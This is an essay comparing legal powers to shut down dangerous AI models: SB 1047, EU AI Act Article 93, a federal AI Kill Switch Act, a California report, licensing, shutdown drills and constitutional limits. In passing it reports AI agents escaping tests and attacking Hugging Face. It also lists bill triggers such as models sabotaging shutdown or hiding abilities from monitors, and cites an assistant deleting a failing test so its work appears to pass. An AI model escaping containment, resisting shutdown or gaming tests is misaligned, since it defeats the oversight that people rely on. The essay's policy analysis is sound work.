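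The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has already made a company destroy AI models. In a 2021 settlement, the photo-app company Everalbum had to delete face-recognition software it had developed with its users' pictures. But the FTC had investigated first, and the company agreed to the settlement.

An official can also ask a judge for an injunction. A judge can restrain a company within a day if lawyers show an immediate danger. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company had endangered the public by neglecting safeguards and monitoring. Bonta sued four months after the attack, so he probably wasn't trying to get a fast order.

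### Four attempts at a specific power

The California Legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models, before training them, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Two years later, after AI agents had escaped from several tests, he asked state agencies how to require a kill switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

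The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November and has no legal force. California's legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law", according to CalMatters. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted for it to take effect immediately.

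A Democrat and a Republican introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. In September it was still with the House Committee on Homeland Security, according to Alex Goryachev (2026), a writer on AI. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

The European Union's power is the only one of the four that is law. Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks). The Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

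| Text | Who must act | What triggers it | How fast | Review | Outside copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of the largest models, operators of large computing clusters | Developer's own safety plan, or a court order | "Promptly" | Courts | Only through cluster operators |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | Companies supplying general-purpose models in the EU | Commission considers a measure "necessary and appropriate" | Normally after a hearing | EU courts | Recall from the EU market |
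| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Companies selling access to very expensive models | A listed incident has occurred | No deadline in hours | Reconsideration, then an appeals court | Not covered |
| California's 2026 report (proposal) | Large developers | Strong evidence of imminent catastrophe or loss of control | Immediately | Courts | Conceded to be difficult |

### Who would have to obey

The federal bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. At $4 per chip per hour, $100 million buys 25 million chip-hours. If each chip can do 2,250 trillion operations a second, the limit is about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the figure in SB 1047, which also required a cost above $100 million. If chip rents halve, the same money buys twice as many operations, so a company could later train an equally capable model without reaching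 the limit. The homeland security secretary would have to update the bill's definitions every year, which could correct this.

A company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, and the company must offer it to others through an API or a similar service. The $500 million threshold spares small businesses, but it also exempts a start-up whose first model is dangerous, because the start-up had no sales the year before. The mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' example would probably be exempt too. A developer that only publishes weights and hosts nothing might also be exempt, although the secretary would have to consider how companies release weights when updating the definitions. A cloud company that resells a leading model under its own name might be covered in its own right, which would be useful in a case like the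 one in June, when officials relied on Anthropic to pass on the order.

### What officials would have to show

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary could give an order only after determining that one of these things had happened:

- a model sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model's unintended behaviour killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
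- a model hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- a model pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The order against Fable 5 would not have qualified, because officials had only a jailbreak that someone might misuse, not an incident. The California proposal does not require an incident, but the state would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency. A few minor software flaws would probably not have met that standard either. So even if Congress or California had adopted these rules, officials would still have needed export law to take Fable 5 offline.

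The July attack is a harder case, because the federal bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The government could argue that what agents do after leaving a test no longer counts as testing. The bill partly supports this, since it defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, but it doesn't define "other structured testing". OpenAI could also argue that it had never offered its research prototype to anyone. Some exclusion is sensible, because developers deliberately provoke models into hiding things or resisting shutdown, and they would do this less if every success counted as an incident. Congress could keep the exclusion but end it when a system reaches a computer outside the test.

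The last trigger on the list is also very broad. A programming assistant that deletes a failing test so that its work appears to succeed is pursuing a goal nobody intended. The secretary would therefore have the power to issue an order, although the bill would require a proportionate response and no sensible official would shut a model down over this.

European officials have more discretion. Under Article 93, the Commission can order a model withdrawn or recalled where "necessary and appropriate", but to demand safety measures because of a large-scale risk, it needs a "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. The AI Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a case like July's might fall outside it. The Commission also has to learn of a danger before it can act. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Institute for Law & AI points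 out that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and has not said whether it reported the Australian Medicare breach to the Commission's AI Office. The institute partly blames uncertainty about what the law requires.

Reporting deadlines also differ. The federal bill would give a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, three weeks after the attack ended. California's panel wants to cut the state's limit for most serious incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and keep the 24-hour limit for imminent catastrophic risks. A 48-hour limit running from 20 July would have made little difference, but it could have helped if it had also covered the breach of the package store on 5 July. The definition of an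 incident therefore matters more here than the number of hours. California now requires reports only of incidents involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

### Acting first and reviewing later

Both American proposals follow the NRC's practice of putting a shutdown order into effect before hearing objections to it. Under the federal bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the request would not suspend the order. The secretary would then have five days to decide, and if the secretary did nothing, the request would be denied. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

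A week is quick, but the review isn't very independent. The secretary who gave the order also decides whether it was right, and can refuse by not responding. An NRC order at least goes before a presiding officer. The federal bill also has no expiry date for an order and no rule for lifting one, so a company could comply fully and still not know how to get its model back. Congress would receive a report on each order, but the bill sets no deadline for it.

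California's panel handled this better. According to UA.News, officials would have to use the least restrictive measures that remove the threat, and cancel the order once the danger had passed. In the meantime, the developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction. The state's emergency office would investigate every shutdown afterwards and revise its guidance.

In the EU, a developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, though in an emergency the Commission can act first and hear the developer later. The Commission may also open a "structured dialogue" before acting and make the developer's promises binding. Such a dialogue would suit a dispute about safeguards, such as the one over Fable 5, much better than an attack in progress.

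The federal bill's fines for disobeying an order could reach $20 million a day. This would ruin a company that barely meets the revenue threshold and takes in about $1.4 million a day. A company with annual sales of $50 billion takes in $137 million a day and could afford the fine for some time. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the larger company, that would be $1.5 billion, or as much as 75 days of the maximum American fine. The attorney general's power to go to court is probably the more serious threat in the American bill, since executives who defy a judge can go to jail.

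### Copies that the texts leave out

SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of every copy and modified version "controlled by a developer". Its sponsor had narrowed an earlier version after open-source developers complained that they couldn't switch off a model they had already published. The definition reflected what a developer can do, but it meant that a model could count as fully shut down while thousands of copies were still running.

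The bill partly made up for this with duties on operators of computing clusters. They would have had to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, keep records about them for seven years, and be able to shut down whatever those customers were training or running. But a cluster counted only if it could do at least 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 44,000 chips that each do 2,250 trillion. A thief who rented one eight-chip server would have escaped these controls, because he would have used too little computing power and could have rented from a company whose cluster was too small to count.

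The federal bill contains nothing comparable. An order under it would go to the company selling the model, which would have to preserve the weights, warn users and confirm that it had complied. The secretary would then have to check this through an audit, an inspection or technical records. These duties are useful for the developer's own copies, but the bill would not require anyone to look for others.

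California's panel went further in one respect. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, reports that developers would have to plan with their cloud providers how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. According to the same article, the panel conceded that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, a limit Maldonado also identifies.

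A legislature could go beyond all four texts and make it an offence to run a particular set of weights once an authority has published an order against it. American law already forbids anyone to possess enriched uranium without a licence. Such an offence would bind the businesses, universities and cloud companies that hold copies openly, which probably have most of the computing power. It would not stop criminals from running the weights, but it would give police grounds to seize their servers.

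### What a licence would add

Officials use an emergency power only once something has gone wrong, and its success then depends on what they know and whether the switch works. An operating licence lets an authority deal with both beforehand. None of the four texts would require AI developers to hold a licence, although California's panel would have the state license the auditors who test their models.

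A proposed California ballot initiative comes closer. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, a commission would issue annual certificates to AI companies, which it could change or revoke. Companies would have to notify the commission before expanding what their systems can do, and it could delay an expansion in limited circumstances. It could also issue emergency orders. The text on file with the California Attorney General's Office lists size criteria for the companies, including annual AI revenue above $500 million and training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

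Licences could require shutdown drills. American reactor owners rehearse a serious accident about every two years while the NRC watches. Suppose a developer and four cloud companies must all act to take a model offline, and each has a 95% chance of doing its part within an hour. If the chances are independent, all five succeed only 77% of the time. If drills raise each company's chance to 99%, all five succeed 95% of the time. Drills would also reveal forgotten copies, like the one OpenAI overlooked in July.

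California's panel wants developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and Al Bayan adds that independent experts would test this regularly. The federal bill would require companies to "maintain" the capability but doesn't mention drills. It would also forgive any technical defect that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. If a shutdown switch failed in an emergency because of an unknown fault, the company might owe nothing as long as it fixed the fault in that time. A successful drill is also only limited evidence that a shutdown would work in an emergency, because the model doesn't resist during the drill. Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

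Regular inspection is another possible condition. Most developers choose and pay their own evaluators, which gives evaluators a reason to avoid displeasing them. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. California's panel suggests that the state could assign auditors instead, and should be able to revoke an auditor's licence for a lack of independence or expertise. The NRC's inspectors avoid this conflict of interest by working for the government, though Davis-Besse showed that independent inspectors can still miss problems.

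A licence could also require an up-to-date register of every place where the developer keeps a model's weights, who can reach them, and which cloud accounts run them. Owners of reactor fuel keep similar records. A register wouldn't reveal hidden copies, but officials would know whom to call when they issued an order. Any copy found elsewhere would also be a violation, whether or not it had done harm.

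The greatest difference between licensing and an emergency shutdown power is that an authority can refuse a licence before anyone depends on the model. The applicant has to show that its model is safe enough. Under an emergency power, officials have to prove that a model is dangerous while customers complain and the company loses money every hour.

Refusing a license requires a review, and reviews take time. The NRC took almost four years to license the new reactors at Vogtle, and an AI model would be obsolete by then. Even a three-month review would use up most of the four-month lead that Epoch AI found closed models have over open-weight ones. It would therefore make more sense to license the company and its security and testing arrangements once, with annual checks, and to review an individual model only when tests show that it has crossed an agreed danger level. Large companies would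 still find the paperwork easier than small ones, which is a drawback of licensing. Setting that level high would reduce the drawback but leave more models unlicensed.

### Whether officials should have the power at all

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that a shutdown order would stop a real emergency and fears that officials would misuse the power. He is probably right about emergencies that involve stolen copies of a model or last only a few hours, but the suspension of Fable 5 is good evidence against him for hosted models.

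His fear of misuse is more serious. The government that shut down Anthropic's models in June was also in a legal dispute with the company, and outsiders couldn't tell how much the dispute influenced the shutdown. Officials acted without a kill switch law. A statute with listed triggers, written findings and a court to appeal to would restrain them better than a private letter, but only if it replaced the older powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave export controls untouched, so an official who couldn't meet its conditions could still write another letter like the one in June. Congress could prevent this by making the new procedure the only way to take an American company's model offline for safety reasons.

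Maldonado accepts that the government needs some power of this kind and wants rules for using it. A company would receive written notice and evidence, a fixed time to fix the problem, and a right to appeal. She suggests handling a jailbreak much as the software industry handles security flaws. The government would tell the company in confidence, the company would repair its safeguards, and regulators would go further only if the repair failed. Even then they would start with something narrow, such as extra safeguards on the one dangerous ability or access for approved users only. She also wants a public system for rating jailbreaks, like the CVE list of software flaws, so that "severe" means the same to everyone. (CVE itself only names flaws; a companion system scores them from 0 to 10.)

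A rough calculation shows that the choice between a full shutdown and blocking only the dangerous ability can depend on the size of the possible harm. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a danger is real, and a real danger would cause $1 billion of harm a day. The expected harm is $50 million a day. A full shutdown averts all of it but costs users and the company $30 million a day, for a net benefit of $20 million. Blocking only the dangerous ability averts 90% of the harm, or $45 million, and costs $3 million, for a net benefit of $42 million. If the possible harm is instead $20 billion a day, the expected harm rises to $1 billion. The net benefit is then $970 million a day for the full shutdown and $897 million for the narrower measure.

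Maldonado makes an exception for credible risks of catastrophic harm, and the calculation supports her. But officials may not know on the first day whether a risk is that serious. They could issue an order that takes effect at once but lapses after, say, three days unless they produce written evidence. If the officials were wrong, the company would lose three days' business. None of the four texts contains a limit like this.

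### Constitutional limits

The US Constitution normally entitles a company to a hearing before the government takes its property or business, but the Supreme Court allows exceptions for emergencies. In 1981 it upheld a law that let inspectors stop dangerous surface mining immediately, partly because mine owners could ask for relief and get an answer within five days. The reconsideration procedure in the AI Kill Switch Act has the same five-day limit. A company might also claim compensation for lost business. That claim would be hard to win if the shutdown was short and was ordered for safety reasons, since in 2002 the Court held that even a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require payment.

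A California shutdown order could switch off a model worldwide, and the company might argue that one state can't regulate business everywhere else. In December 2025, President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He can't cancel a state law himself, but Congress can override one.

The First Amendment, which protects free speech, is a greater obstacle to licensing than to emergency orders. American courts are very suspicious of any rule that requires official permission to publish. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. A licence for AI models would instead put that burden on the developer, which is the main advantage of licensing.

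Courts haven't settled whether First Amendment protections apply to AI models. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption software, but added that the government may regulate what the code does. In 2025 a judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech. Restricting a hosted service looks more like regulating a business, while publishing a model's weights is closer to publishing code. The Constitution may therefore give the most protection to published weights, which nobody can recall.

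The nearest precedent is a nuclear case from March 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin used the Atomic Energy Act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. He accepted that the order restrained the press, but thought that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war. Six months later a newspaper in Madison published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case.
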